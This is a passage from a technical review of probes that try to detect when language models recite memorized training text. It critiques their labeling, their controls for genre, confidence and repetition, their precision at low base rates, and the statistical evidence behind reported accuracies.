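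Slonski points out that the novel text in this larger set is random, so the probe could have learned to detect genre instead of recitation. He therefore tested the two-layer probe on a curated set in which memorized and novel texts came from the same kinds of source, and its accuracy stayed near 100 percent.

This is the most important test in the paper, but the paper never states that the curated texts are separate from the ones he used to choose the neurons. If they are the same, a high score is almost guaranteed, because he selected neurons that separated these texts and the probe learned to copy one of those neurons. The result would still be evidence that the probe doesn't rely only on genre, since the two halves of the set don't differ in genre, but it wouldn't be an independent measurement of accuracy. That would require new pairs of texts, collected after he had chosen the neuron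 and trained the probe.

Slonski also applied his method to repetition, where the model copies text from earlier in the prompt, and again got nearly 100 percent accuracy. He takes this as a sign that the method is versatile. But one would expect high scores for almost any property if an activation supplies the labels and a filter removes the unclear cases. A control like Rupa and Andy's would help, but Slonski reports none. They trained their probes to distinguish two sets of novel paraphrases, to find out how much accuracy comes from differences in wording alone.

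### The audit of high-loss sequences

Some sequences that the probe classified as memorized had an average loss above 2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 13 percent for the correct token. Slonski read 1,000 of them and sorted them by hand.

| Category | Share | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A few large losses in otherwise well-predicted text | 79.2% | Memorized |
| Calls to action ("Click here to...") | 10.6% | Not truly memorized |
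| Disclaimers ("By clicking next, you agree that we...") | 7.4% | Not truly memorized |
| Others | 2.8% | Unexplained |

The first category is mostly templates. A website may use the same paragraph for thousands of businesses and change only the name and a few details. If 16 of the paragraph's 20 tokens have a loss of 0.1 and the other four have a loss of 10, the average loss is 2.08, even though the model predicted most of the paragraph almost perfectly.

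It is reasonable to call the fixed wording in these sequences memorized, but not the names, which the model failed to predict. It is also unclear why a paragraph repeated across a website counts as memorized while "By clicking next, you agree that we" does not, since the model has probably seen both many times. Slonski reports no extraction test or corpus search that would justify the distinction. A stricter test would delete the templates from the training data and retrain the model, as *Train Once, Answer All* did with 1,000 memorized sequences, but few researchers can afford that for an audit.

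The 79.2 percent is not the probe's precision, because the audit covers only flagged sequences with a high loss. False alarms are most likely on predictable text, such as numbered lists and stock phrases, which has a low loss and so would have been left out of the audit. Slonski also examined every sequence with an average loss below 1 that his probes had classified as neither memorized nor repeated. He attributed all of them to memorization, repetition or other known mechanisms, but he doesn't say how many were memorized passages that the probe had missed.

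In every audited case, the activations he had used to identify memorized text also classified the sequence as memorized. He concludes that the probes are not at fault. This is true in the narrow sense that they learned what he trained them to learn, but a user gets the same false alarm whether the error began with the probe or with the neuron it copies.

### Labels based on loss

To reduce these errors, Slonski trained new probes to output a degree of memorization instead of a yes or no. Novel tokens kept the label 0. Tokens that the neuron had marked as memorized received

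label = (1 − min(loss, 2)/2)²

His memorized speeches had an average loss of 0.15, which gives (1 − 0.15/2)² ≈ 0.86. A loss of 1 gives 0.25, and any loss of 2 or more gives 0.

| Loss | Probability of the correct token | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0 |

When the loss is small, the label is almost equal to the probability that the model gave the correct token, because that probability is e^(−loss) and both are approximately 1 − loss near zero. Slonski describes a "slightly memorized" sentence in which the model gives "provide" a probability of 80 percent and "supply" 10 percent, so the label for "provide" would be 0.79. Within the stretches that the neuron selects, the new probe therefore learns to estimate how likely the model is to get the next word right. This is useful for templates, where the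 model can predict the fixed wording with high confidence but not the name, but it also makes the probe depend more on the model's confidence.

With the new probe, the average output on misclassified tokens fell from 0.91 to 0.27, and the average on correctly identified memorized tokens fell from 0.94 to 0.82. The new probe therefore distinguishes the two groups much better, though it is somewhat less sensitive to memorized tokens. The averages don't show how many memorized tokens now fall below a given threshold, which would require the new probe's recall (the share of memorized tokens it flags) and its false-positive rate.

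The word "misclassified" is also awkward because the audit had classified four-fifths of the high-loss sequences as memorized. If the drop to 0.27 includes those, the new probe gives low scores to text that Slonski considers memorized. One kind of label marks whether a token sits inside a familiar passage, while the other marks whether the model can produce that token from memory. The second is more relevant for finding text that a model would leak word for word.

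### Precision when memorized tokens are rare

All of these accuracies come from balanced sets. For text with other base rates, let r be the probe's recall, f its false-positive rate and b the base rate. Then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Suppose a probe has 99 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate. If 1 percent of tokens are memorized, a text of 100,000 tokens contains 1,000 memorized tokens and 99,000 novel ones. The probe flags 990 of each, so half of the tokens it flags are novel. If only 0.1 percent are memorized, it flags 99 memorized tokens and 999 novel ones, and its precision is 9 percent.

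| Share of tokens memorized | Precision at 1% false positives | Precision at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.25% | 20% | 71% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% |

The right-hand column is roughly what Slonski's headline figure would imply if it held for every token and the errors were split evenly between the classes. Even then, half the alarms would be false at the lowest base rate. Raising precision to 90 percent at that base rate would require a false-positive rate of about one in 9,000 novel tokens, which is too low to measure with a test set of only a few thousand novel tokens.

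The true base rate depends on the text. Slonski kept one million memorized tokens out of about 400 million, or 0.25 percent, but he doesn't say whether his rule found more, and the rule ignored short recitations.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) measured how often text written by OLMo 3, an open model, contains spans of at least 50 tokens that also occur in its training data. At least one of ten outputs contained such a span for 5.9 percent of generic prompts, 10.7 percent of specific prompts, and 22.2 percent of prompts that supplied a prefix. To convert these shares of prompts into rough shares of tokens, suppose that each output is 500 tokens long and that each prompt with a match produced a single 50-token span across its ten outputs. Copied text then makes up about 0.06 percent of all tokens for generic prompts and 0.22 percent for prompts with a prefix. Longer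 or more frequent spans would raise both numbers. At these rates, the probe with 1 percent false positives would have a precision of about 6 percent for generic prompts and 18 percent for prompts with a prefix.

Published false-positive rates can be much higher than 1 percent. *CopyShield* (2026), a benchmark of defenses against copyright infringement by language models, includes a logistic regression probe that reads the last token of a prompt and predicts whether the model will reproduce copyrighted text. The probe labels each prompt once, which is easier than labeling every token. Trained on 400 copyright-related inputs and 400 neutral ones, it had an AUC of 0.936 and flagged 87 percent of the positives and 11.3 percent of the negatives. If one prompt in 100 would lead to copyrighted text, only about 7 percent of the prompts it flagged would be true positives. The system replaces the model's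 answer with a refusal whenever the probe flags a prompt, so it would refuse about one harmless prompt in nine.

### Errors on neighboring tokens

A probe with a false-positive rate of 1 percent tends to make its errors in blocks, rather than on single words scattered through a document. Neighboring activations share much of their content because of attention, and neighboring tokens usually belong to the same sentence and the same template. Whatever made a probe wrongly flag "By clicking" is likely to still be present at "you agree".

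Requiring several consecutive tokens removes stray errors but does little to stop the probe from misclassifying a whole phrase as memorized. If a neuron misfired independently on 1 percent of novel tokens, it would misfire on ten in a row about once in 10²⁰ attempts. In Slonski's audit, however, the calls to action and disclaimers had all passed the ten-token rule.

A standard approximation shows how much less evidence dependent tokens provide than independent ones. For N tokens in groups of m,

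effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between errors in the same group. The hand-labeled set has 50 tokens per text on average. With independent errors (ρ = 0), an accuracy of 99 percent would have a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. If ρ is 0.1, the set is worth about 1,700 independent tokens and the margin is 0.5 points. If ρ is 0.5, it is worth fewer than 400, and the margin is a full point, as large as the neuron's whole error rate. The actual value of ρ is unknown.

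The same problem affects the two million tokens that the neuron labeled. If a random split puts one word of a license in the training set and the next word in the validation set, the probe is tested on a passage it was trained on. Slonski doesn't say whether he kept each document entirely in one set.

### Token-level probes on newer models

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* takes its labels from a comparison of two models, and applies the method to Pythia 2.8B and to newer models such as Qwen2.5-7B. For each token it computes

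ω = log p_target(token) − log p_reference(token)

where the target is the model under study and the reference has had less exposure to the text. For Pythia 2.8B, the reference is the same model after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. As with "to" and "proposition" in the Gettysburg Address, ω is close to zero where both models expect the word and high where only the target does.

The researchers checked these labels more directly than Slonski checked his neuron, by comparing models trained with and without particular sequences to find the positions where training on a sequence had helped most. Scores from a pair of Pythia 2.8B models identified those positions in Pythia 6.9B with an AUC of 0.95. The target model's confidence had an AUC of 0.48, which is no better than guessing.

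Turning ω into two classes is harder. The method counts every position with ω above zero as high-signal. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, 47 to 94 percent of positions met this threshold, many of them barely. A positive ω may also reflect general learning, since a fully trained model predicts ordinary English better than an early version of itself. The researchers therefore don't treat ω as a true memorization label for individual tokens, and they report no token-level accuracy to compare with the 99.9 percent.

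Their probe is a single direction in the model's activations. They calculate it from the activations at high-signal and low-signal positions and from gradients, which show how small changes in the activations would affect the model's predictions. The probe fires when an activation extends past a set threshold along this direction. For Pythia 2.8B, they set the threshold so that 10 percent of positions in ordinary Pile text would exceed it.

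The researchers then counted the sequences in which the probe fired at least once while the model was writing. The Pythia test used 480 memorized sequences and 1,174 random ones from the Pile. The Qwen test used 884 answers the model had memorized when the researchers trained it further on math problems, and 166 correct answers to new problems.

| Consecutive positions required | Pythia 2.8B, memorized | Pythia 2.8B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-7B, memorized | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary |
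|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.9% | 78.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 89.4% | 49.7% | 89.3% | 83.7% |
| 3 | 85.2% | 31.5% | 58.0% | 48.8% |

The probe would be nearly useless as an alarm for recited passages. On Pythia, with three consecutive positions and one sequence in 100 memorized, fewer than 3 percent of alarms would be correct. On Qwen, the probe barely distinguishes memorized sequences from others. The Pythia figures may overstate the probe's accuracy, because the researchers had used the memorized sequences to calculate its direction. However, they built the probe to decide where to adjust the model's activations, and they chose a threshold that makes it fire often. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more recitations.

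Firings also cluster in the Qwen results. In a related test on the same model, the probe fired at 7.8 percent of positions. If firings were independent, two in a row would occur at about 0.6 percent of positions, but they occurred at 2.1 percent. The comparison is approximate because the 7.8 and 2.1 percent figures come from separate runs, in which the adjustments changed the text differently. Because firings cluster, the researchers resample whole sequences instead of tokens when they estimate uncertainty.

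Researchers can also score tokens without training a probe. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to get the next-token probabilities at that depth. In the later layers, memorized tokens often had probabilities more than 0.5 higher than unmemorized ones. A trained probe should have to beat a simple cut-off on such probabilities, but Slonski doesn't report how accurate that cut-off would be on his own labeled tokens.

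*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) scores tokens using the training corpus instead. For each token, one of its measures finds the longest run of immediately preceding words that also appears with that token in the corpus. It then counts how often each of the model's 20 most probable candidates for that position follows the same run in the corpus. A high score means that the model favors the most frequent continuations. Researchers could use these scores to check a probe against evidence that does not come from the model's activations, at least for models with public training data. They would have to allow for common phrases, though, because "States" follows "the United" so often that it could score highly even in a sentence that was not in the training data.

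## Could the probe be detecting genre, confidence or repetition instead?

Memorized text tends to come from certain genres, such as scripture, speeches and licenses, and models predict it with unusual confidence. Reciting also resembles copying from the prompt, because both reproduce text word for word. A probe that detected genre, confidence or copying could therefore match most of the memorization labels. To rule these out, researchers need cases where the explanations predict different scores, such as a novel speech, a confident prediction that doesn't come from recitation, or a passage the model can copy from its prompt.

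### Genre

Most of the novel text in Slonski's training data was random web text, so genre is the most obvious shortcut for his probes. To test how easily genre cues could mislead them, he took speeches that Pythia 1B had not memorized and put a short text before each. He then averaged the probe's output, on a scale from 0 (novel) to 100 (memorized), over the first 20 usable tokens of the speech. The model's layers are numbered 0 to 15.

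| Text before the novel speech | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 14.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| "Here is a text" | 63.8 | 30.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "Here is a random text" | 56.2 | 15.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "Here is a very famous speech" | 67.6 | 53.2 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| "Here is a passage from the Bible" | 85.9 | 58.4 | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| Five novel speeches | 44.8 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
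| Five memorized speeches | 87.5 | 76.4 | 52.0 | 25.1 |

Mentioning the Bible raises the layer 5 score from 14.3 to 58.4, although the speech hasn't changed. Even "Here is a text" doubles the score, and the word "random" cancels that effect. Early-layer scores therefore depend partly on cues about what kind of text is coming. By layer 15, mentioning the Bible has almost no effect, and the score is only 2.2.

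Genre also can't explain the layer 15 scores of the speeches, because memorized speeches average 98.6 and novel ones average 0.0. Misleading cues hardly lower the score of a memorized speech, which is 98.6 after "Here is a random text", 98.9 when Slonski names the wrong source, and 89.9 when he puts the speech in the middle of an unrelated book. He may have used some of these speeches to choose his neurons, so the gap could be smaller on new speeches.

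The result with five memorized speeches is harder to dismiss, because the novel speech that follows them averages 25.1 in the last layer. Genre is not the cause, since the same speech averages 0.0 after five novel speeches. The cause may be that attention carries information from the recited passages into the activations for the new speech. The average also doesn't show how many false alarms there would be. At the usual threshold, an average of 25 could mean five false alarms in the first 20 tokens, if five scored 100 and the rest scored 0, or none, if every token scored 25.

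Slonski reports that the effect typically disappears after those 20 tokens and that the model's predictions hardly change. The probe's score can therefore rise when the model isn't reciting memorized text. On a page of famous quotations, the probe may give false alarms in the first sentence or two of commentary after a quotation.

### Confidence

Slonski found an activation that correlates with the model's certainty about the next token. He calls it neuron 1668, although it is one of the 2,048 coordinates of the residual stream, not an MLP neuron. Its values are unusually large from layer 4 onward, and lower values correspond to greater certainty. At layer 13, its correlation with the probability of the model's top prediction is about −0.7, so it accounts for roughly half of the variation in that probability.

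Slonski looked for residual stream activations that separated memorized from novel tokens, and the same coordinate ranked at the top. A researcher who used it to detect memorization would have chosen a certainty detector, which would also respond to copied text, recalled facts and the second half of a split word.

A trained probe can mistake confidence for memorization. Suppose the model is confident about 95 percent of the memorized tokens in a balanced training set and 20 percent of the novel ones. A probe that detects only confidence correctly classifies 95 percent of the memorized tokens and 80 percent of the novel ones, for an accuracy of 87.5 percent. Training can produce such a probe because relying on confidence gives the wrong answer on few examples. If the researcher adds enough lists and stock phrases to the novel text that the model is confident about 60 percent of its tokens,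 the same probe's accuracy falls to 67.5 percent. If the model is confident about the same share of both groups, accuracy falls to 50 percent, and the probe has to use some other difference to do better than chance.

To avoid mistaking confidence for memorization, Slonski tested his candidate labeling neurons on novel text that the model predicted confidently. This protects the probe only indirectly. The probe's own novel examples came from web text, which contains fewer long stretches of confident prediction, and he gives no score for the finished probe on novel text that the model predicted confidently.

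Another of his tests suggests that the probe detects more than confidence. He inserted a period after every word of the memorized speeches, as in "I . have . the . best", which made the model's predictions much worse. In one speech, a period before "blood" in "tears and blood" reduced the word's probability from nearly 100 percent to 50 percent, with "sweat" getting the rest. The probe still detected the memorized speeches, though with lower scores. But the model still predicted them better than novel speeches with the same periods, so some difference in confidence remained.

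Confidence is a more serious problem for Rupa and Andy, because their selection by likelihood required the model to predict memorized passages better than their controls. For Pythia 70M, a memorized passage needed an average log-probability above −2 per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of more than 13.5 percent. Its control needed an average below −3, which corresponds to less than 5 percent.

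Rupa and Andy's probe on GPT-2 Medium may have detected confidence instead of memorization. It classified their novel code samples as memorized at several depths. They consider this correct at depth 21, because several of the samples had typical token probabilities of 24 to 33 percent, high enough to pass their test for memorization. But a probe that detected only confidence would also have flagged predictable code. They also note that predictable boilerplate gets a high likelihood whether or not the model has stored it.

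A later set of 30 memorized passages from the Pile was selected by ranking passages by how often the model's top prediction matched the true next token, instead of by likelihood. The controls came from the same parts of the Pile in the same proportions. This selection confirms that the passages were in the training data and balances their sources, but it doesn't remove the difference in predictability. The top prediction was right for 98 percent of the tokens in the memorized passages and 35 percent in the controls.

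### Repetition

A model can reproduce a passage it never saw in training if the passage is already in its prompt. Suppose a prompt contains the invented sentence "The heron kept its ledger in a teapot" and later repeats "The heron kept its ledger in a". Attention can find the earlier occurrence and copy the next word, so the model predicts "teapot". Slonski saw signs of this process in Pythia 1B. In early layers, many attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) focused on earlier copies of the current token. In later layers, the focus moved to the token after the earlier copy.

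*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) shows that a model can reproduce text exactly without having memorized it. The researchers told OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat the first 50 tokens of 6,000 Wikipedia articles word for word. Half of the articles were in its training data, and half were published too late to be included. The model performed the same on both halves, so exact output in this test is not evidence of memorization.

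Slonski trained a separate probe to detect repetition and compared its scores with the memorization probe's. He preceded a memorized speech with either five exact copies of it or five versions rewritten with synonyms.

| Text before the memorized speech | Memorization, layer 5 | Memorization, layer 15 | Repetition, layer 5 | Repetition, layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 98.6 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
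| Five rewritten versions | 12.4 | 47.2 | 86.8 | 44.6 |
| Five exact copies | 15.2 | 40.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

With exact copies, the memorization probe's score fell from 98.6 to 40.8 at layer 15, while the repetition score reached 100. If the memorization probe detected repetition, its score should have risen. The drop is also the best evidence in the paper that confidence isn't the whole explanation. Pythia 1B predicts repeated text with a loss close to zero, so a probe that detected only confidence would have kept a high score.

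The fall is partly due to the method, though, because Slonski chose a labeling neuron that did not mark repeated text as memorized. The two scores move in opposite directions, which he calls a "tug-of-war" between recitation and copying, but he says he can't be certain that the two processes compete.

A score of 40.8 is also hard to judge, because the model has memorized the speech and can also copy it. A novel speech repeated five times would be a clearer test, since the model could only copy it and any high score would be a false positive. Slonski doesn't report this case.

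The probe is sensitive to exact wording, even when genre and subject stay the same. With five of the rewritten versions in the prompt, the original speech scored 47.2 at layer 15. When Slonski rewrote that speech with synonyms too, the score fell to 4.2.

The repetition probe can catch inexact copies, such as a web address that repeats a page's title with hyphens. But like the memorization probe, it may not be detecting a single process. More than half of the residual stream's coordinates at layer 11 separated repeated text from other text. Slonski thinks it unlikely that the model uses so much of the stream for repetition, and one coordinate, neuron 1668, responds to both copying and recitation.

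### Matching the novel text in genre and loss

A researcher can control for genre and confidence together by pairing each memorized token with a novel token that comes from the same kind of text and has the same loss. If the model gives "proposition" a probability of 0.97 in the Gettysburg Address, its match could be a word from an unknown speech that the model predicts with the same probability. A probe that detected only genre or confidence would score 50 percent on such pairs.

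Confident predictions in novel prose are mostly easy words, such as "of" after "in front". Matching on loss alone could therefore fill the novel group with function words while the memorized group kept its nouns, and the probe could learn the difference between "of" and "proposition". Individual words leave clear traces in the activations. Slonski found an MLP neuron in layer 11 whose values for "the" formed a separate cluster from those for other memorized and novel tokens. It is safer to match the word as well, for example by comparing a recited "of" with an equally predictable "of" in a novel speech.

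A reference model with less exposure to the text can help check the matches. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* found that, in ordinary text from the Pile, tokens that the model under study predicted better than the reference were 7.7 times as likely as other tokens to fall inside a 20-token verbatim reproduction. A token that the model predicts confidently, but no better than the reference does, is a good candidate for the novel group unless both models have memorized the passage it comes from.

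This matched test is deliberately harder than ordinary use, where a detector may reasonably use confidence as one clue because recitation makes models confident. A low score on matched tokens would mean the probe adds little information beyond the model's output probabilities, which are much easier to obtain.

### Random labels

A powerful probe can also score well by learning a label for each word, and random-label checks address this problem. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes that read the activations of ELMo, an early language model, and predicted each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random tags.

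| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large two-layer probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but it learns the random tags far better. Its high accuracy on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

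*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes this design because the control gives each word a single tag, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The objection applies even more strongly to memorization, because almost any word can appear in both memorized and new text. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that the same probes were substantially less accurate on random tags when applied to a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe.

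The bigger limitation for memorization probes is that a test with random labels can't show whether a probe detects memorization or only genre or confidence, because shuffling the labels breaks their connection with all three. A probe that detected only scripture could score 95 percent with the real labels and 50 percent with shuffled ones, and so pass the test without detecting memorization.

Rupa and Andy used shuffled labels for a different purpose, to check their training and testing procedure. They trained the probe on shuffled labels and tested it on a passage left out of training. Across four Pythia models, the average accuracy was within 0.014 of 0.5, which is evidence that the procedure doesn't produce high scores by itself. Two of their other controls, comparing pairs of novel paraphrases and testing an untrained model, reveal more about what the probe detects.

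### A classifier that sees only the text

If a classifier with no access to the activations does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence of anything beyond the text. The usual choice is a TF-IDF classifier, which applies logistic regression to each text's word counts after giving less weight to words that occur in many texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a TF-IDF classifier and a classifier that always chooses the most common label.

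An experiment on AI agents shows why probes should be compared with a text classifier as well as with shuffled labels. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had Qwen3-8B move files in a small simulated file system, where it was supposed to leave locked files alone. They trained linear probes to predict from the model's activations whether each of four files was locked. The probes had an average accuracy of 0.791, with locked and unlocked cases weighted equally, compared with 0.490 when the labels were shuffled and 0.775 for a TF-IDF classifier that read the same transcript. The 95 percent interval for the difference between the probes and the classifier ran from −0.4 to 3.7 percentage points, so the probes had no clear advantage.

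Two classifiers can have similar accuracy for different reasons, and testing them on misleading text can help distinguish them. In one experiment, a background process sometimes switched a file between locked and unlocked and announced which file had changed but not its new state, so the last state written in the transcript was out of date. On these cases, the AUC of newly fitted probes fell from about 0.9 to between 0.54 and 0.61, which indicates that they had mostly been recovering what the transcript stated.

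A probe's advantage over a text classifier can also differ between models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared probes for sycophantic answers, which flatter or agree with the user, with TF-IDF text classifiers. The text classifiers' AUC was 0.01 to 0.03 lower than the probes' for Gemma 3 12B and 0.03 to 0.08 lower for Llama 3.1 8B.

For memorization, the text classifier has to be tested on passages it wasn't trained on. Otherwise it could recognize the Gettysburg Address from "score" and "proposition". It can still learn from its training passages that words such as "hereby" and "thou" are common in memorized text, so its accuracy on the test passages is a good measure of how well genre predicts memorization. That accuracy should be high when the novel examples are random web pages and much lower when they are matched speeches and licenses.

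Neither of the two main probe studies includes this comparison:

| Control | Slonski | Rupa and Andy |
|---|---|---|
| Novel text from the same genre | In the hand-labeled and curated sets, but not in the main training set | Yes |
| Novel text with the same loss | No, but he used confident novel text to choose the labeling neuron | No |
| Shuffled labels | No | Yes |
| Text-only classifier | No | No, but one test with matched vocabulary |

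In the matched-vocabulary test, Rupa and Andy built 12 memorized continuations for Pythia 70M and paired each with a control that had the same opening. The two groups used the same words about equally often, so a classifier that only counted words could barely have told them apart. The probe's accuracy on continuations left out of training was between 59 and 73 percent, depending on the depth, which suggests that the activations contain some information beyond word choice. In the main test on that model, their probes reached 99 percent at the best depth. Vocabulary may explain part of that higher score, though the two tests also used different passages.

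## Can a probe recognize a memorized passage it was not trained on?

A memorization probe is most useful on passages that nobody has labeled yet. To find out whether it works on them, researchers have to test it on passages it was not trained on, so they need to put each labeled passage entirely in either the training set or the test set. If the words of the Gettysburg Address are split between the two, the probe can get the test words right by recognizing the speech, without detecting recitation.

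### How a split can inflate accuracy

Suppose a researcher has eight labeled passages of 100 tokens each. The four memorized passages are copies of the MIT License from two software projects, the 23rd Psalm, and the Gettysburg Address. The four novel passages are two almost identical delivery notices from one online shop, a little-known hymn, and a senator's speech. Suppose also that a probe has learned nothing about memorization. It gives its training passages and near copies of them the labels from training, and it labels everything else at random.

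| What the researcher holds out | What the training set still contains | Accuracy of this probe |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of all tokens | Other tokens from every test passage | 100% |
| One passage at a time | A near copy of four of the eight passages | 75% |
| One source at a time | Nothing from the test source | 50% |

A source is the common origin of related texts, such as a license template or a shop's website. When the researcher holds out one passage at a time, the probe still classifies both licenses and both delivery notices correctly, because the other copy of each is in the training set. On the remaining four passages it does no better than chance, getting half of the tokens right. To show that the probe fails on new sources, the researcher has to hold out all the passages from a source together.

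Splitting by source is harder with web data. Slonski's audit found many paragraphs that a website repeats with only a name changed, so a split that keeps every document whole can still put the same template in both the training and test sets. The researcher would have to group near copies first, then assign each group to a single set.

A researcher who tries a probe at 25 depths and reports the highest test accuracy is also using the test passages to choose the depth, so the score will be somewhat too high. Averaging the accuracy over all depths avoids this problem.

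### Leaving out one passage at a time

Rupa and Andy used the second kind of split. They have revised their paper substantially since its first version and changed its title. In the latest version, the procedure is:

1. Collect passages to which the model assigns a high likelihood. Most are the openings of software licenses, but the set also includes the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" and a standard piece of Python code.
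2. Write a control for each passage by replacing its distinctive terms while keeping its length and style. The MIT License begins "Permission is hereby granted", and its control begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions".
3. Put 24 short neutral prefixes, such as "Here is a passage:", before every passage and every control, one at a time. Record the residual stream at the final token, at every depth.
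4. Set aside one passage and its control. At each depth, train a logistic regression probe on the rest, then test it on the 24 versions of the missing passage and the 24 versions of its control.
5. Repeat this for every passage and average the accuracies.

With seven passages, each probe is trained on 288 activations and tested on 48. A probe can't identify memorized text from the prefix alone, because each prefix appears before both memorized and control text.

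Test accuracy matters much more than training accuracy here. The 288 activations come from only 12 texts, and a probe on GPT-2 Medium has 1,024 weights, so it could almost certainly fit any labeling of those texts. To classify the held-out passage correctly, the probe must use something that passage shares with the other memorized ones.

#### Two nulls and a gap

The shared property may not be memorization, so the researchers compare the probe's accuracy with two nulls. The first, the shuffled-label null, stays close to 0.5.

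The second null uses another paraphrase of each passage. The researchers train the probe to separate the first set of paraphrases from the second and test it on a pair left out of training. The model has memorized neither set, so any accuracy above chance must come from another systematic difference. For example, if the writer tended to add negations to the first set and old-fashioned words to the second, a probe could detect that. In the middle layers, the probe's accuracy on this null reaches about 0.7 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 for the newer, 7.24-billion-parameter Mistral-7B. Anyone who compared the probe only with chance accuracy of 0.5 would have mistaken this difference for memorization.

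The memorization gap at depth d is

g(d) = (accuracy on memorized text against controls) − (accuracy on one paraphrase against another)

If the first accuracy is 0.90 and the second is 0.60, the gap is +0.30. The researchers average this gap over all depths except the embedding output, where the probe can easily identify the current token.

| Model | Passages | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 8 | +0.347 |
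| GPT-2 Medium | 7 | +0.191 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | +0.297 |
| Pythia 70M | 7 | +0.323 |
| Pythia 160M | 7 | +0.278 |
| Pythia 410M | 7 | +0.334 |
| Pythia 1B | 7 | +0.274 |

The gap is positive on every model and has no consistent trend with model size in the Pythia family. At the best depth, it is +0.537 on Pythia 70M with eight passages (+0.643 with seven), +0.449 on GPT-2 Medium, and +0.471 on Mistral-7B.

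The gap is hard to compare between models because it depends on the null as well as the probe's accuracy. It can't exceed 1 minus the null. If the null is 0.8, a probe with 95 percent accuracy has a gap of only +0.15, even though it makes a quarter as many errors as the null. A null below chance inflates the gap. For Pythia 70M with seven passages, an earlier version of the paper gives an average accuracy of 0.772 and an average null of 0.449. Measuring from 0.5 instead of the null would shrink the gap from +0.323 to +0.272. For GPT-2 Medium, the accuracy is 0.749 and the null is 0.558, so the same change would raise the gap from +0.191 to +0.249. Much of the apparent difference between these two models therefore comes from the null.

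The null can fall below chance because the difference between two paraphrases can point in opposite directions for different passages. If the first paraphrase is more formal than the second for six licenses but less formal for the seventh, a probe trained on the six will get the seventh wrong more than half the time. With so few passages, one or two such cases can noticeably lower the average.

### How much evidence are seven passages?

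For GPT-2 Medium, the procedure produces 7 × 48 = 336 test predictions at each depth. These are far from independent, because they come from only 14 texts, such as the MIT License, each tested in 24 versions with different short prefixes. If errors on versions of the same text have a correlation of 0.9 (an invented but plausible value), the effective sample size is 336 / (1 + 23 × 0.9), or about 15, which is close to the number of texts.

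On GPT-2 Medium, the mean gap depends much more on the choice of passages than on the choice of prefixes. Rupa and Andy drew new sets of 24 prefixes from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the gap 100 times. The 95 percent interval ran from +0.184 to +0.203. They then used the jackknife, which drops one passage at a time and repeats the whole analysis on the remaining six. The gap ranged from +0.095 to +0.250, so removing a single passage can halve it.

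| Passage dropped | Mean gap on the other six |
|---|---|
| BSD license | +0.095 |
| GPL header | +0.147 |
| Creative Commons | +0.185 |
| MIT License | +0.196 |
| Apache License | +0.227 |
| Python code | +0.228 |
| Lorem ipsum | +0.250 |

All seven gaps are positive, which the researchers take as evidence that no single passage is responsible for the result. That is correct, but it doesn't show that the gap would be positive for a new set of passages. The standard jackknife formula estimates this from the same seven values θ₁ to θ₇:

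standard error = √( (6/7) × Σ(θᵢ − mean)² )

The result is about 0.12, so a rough 95 percent interval for the mean gap is +0.19 plus or minus 0.24, which includes zero. The formula is crude for a sample this small, but an interval based on prefixes alone is too narrow.

Repeating the training with different random seeds doesn't help either. On GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B, five seeds gave nearly identical gaps. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so training produces the same probe from any starting point.

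The comparison with the shuffled-label null needs similar caution. In the four Pythia models, the results are between 5.1 and 8.2 standard deviations above it. But if the shuffle assigns labels to individual activations, some versions of the MIT License are labeled "memorized" and others "novel". The probe then has nothing consistent to learn, so the null accuracies cluster tightly around 0.5. Their standard deviation is therefore small, but it doesn't reflect how much the result would vary with different passages.

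A stricter test would swap the labels of whole passages. Each memorized passage and its control can either keep their labels or exchange them, so seven pairs allow 2⁷ = 128 arrangements. Exchanging the labels in every pair gives the same accuracy as exchanging none, which leaves 64 distinct cases. If the true labels gave the highest accuracy of all, the p-value would be 1/64, or about 0.016, the lowest possible with seven pairs. With the five pairs for Mistral-7B, the lowest possible p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06, so no accuracy could meet the usual 0.05 standard.

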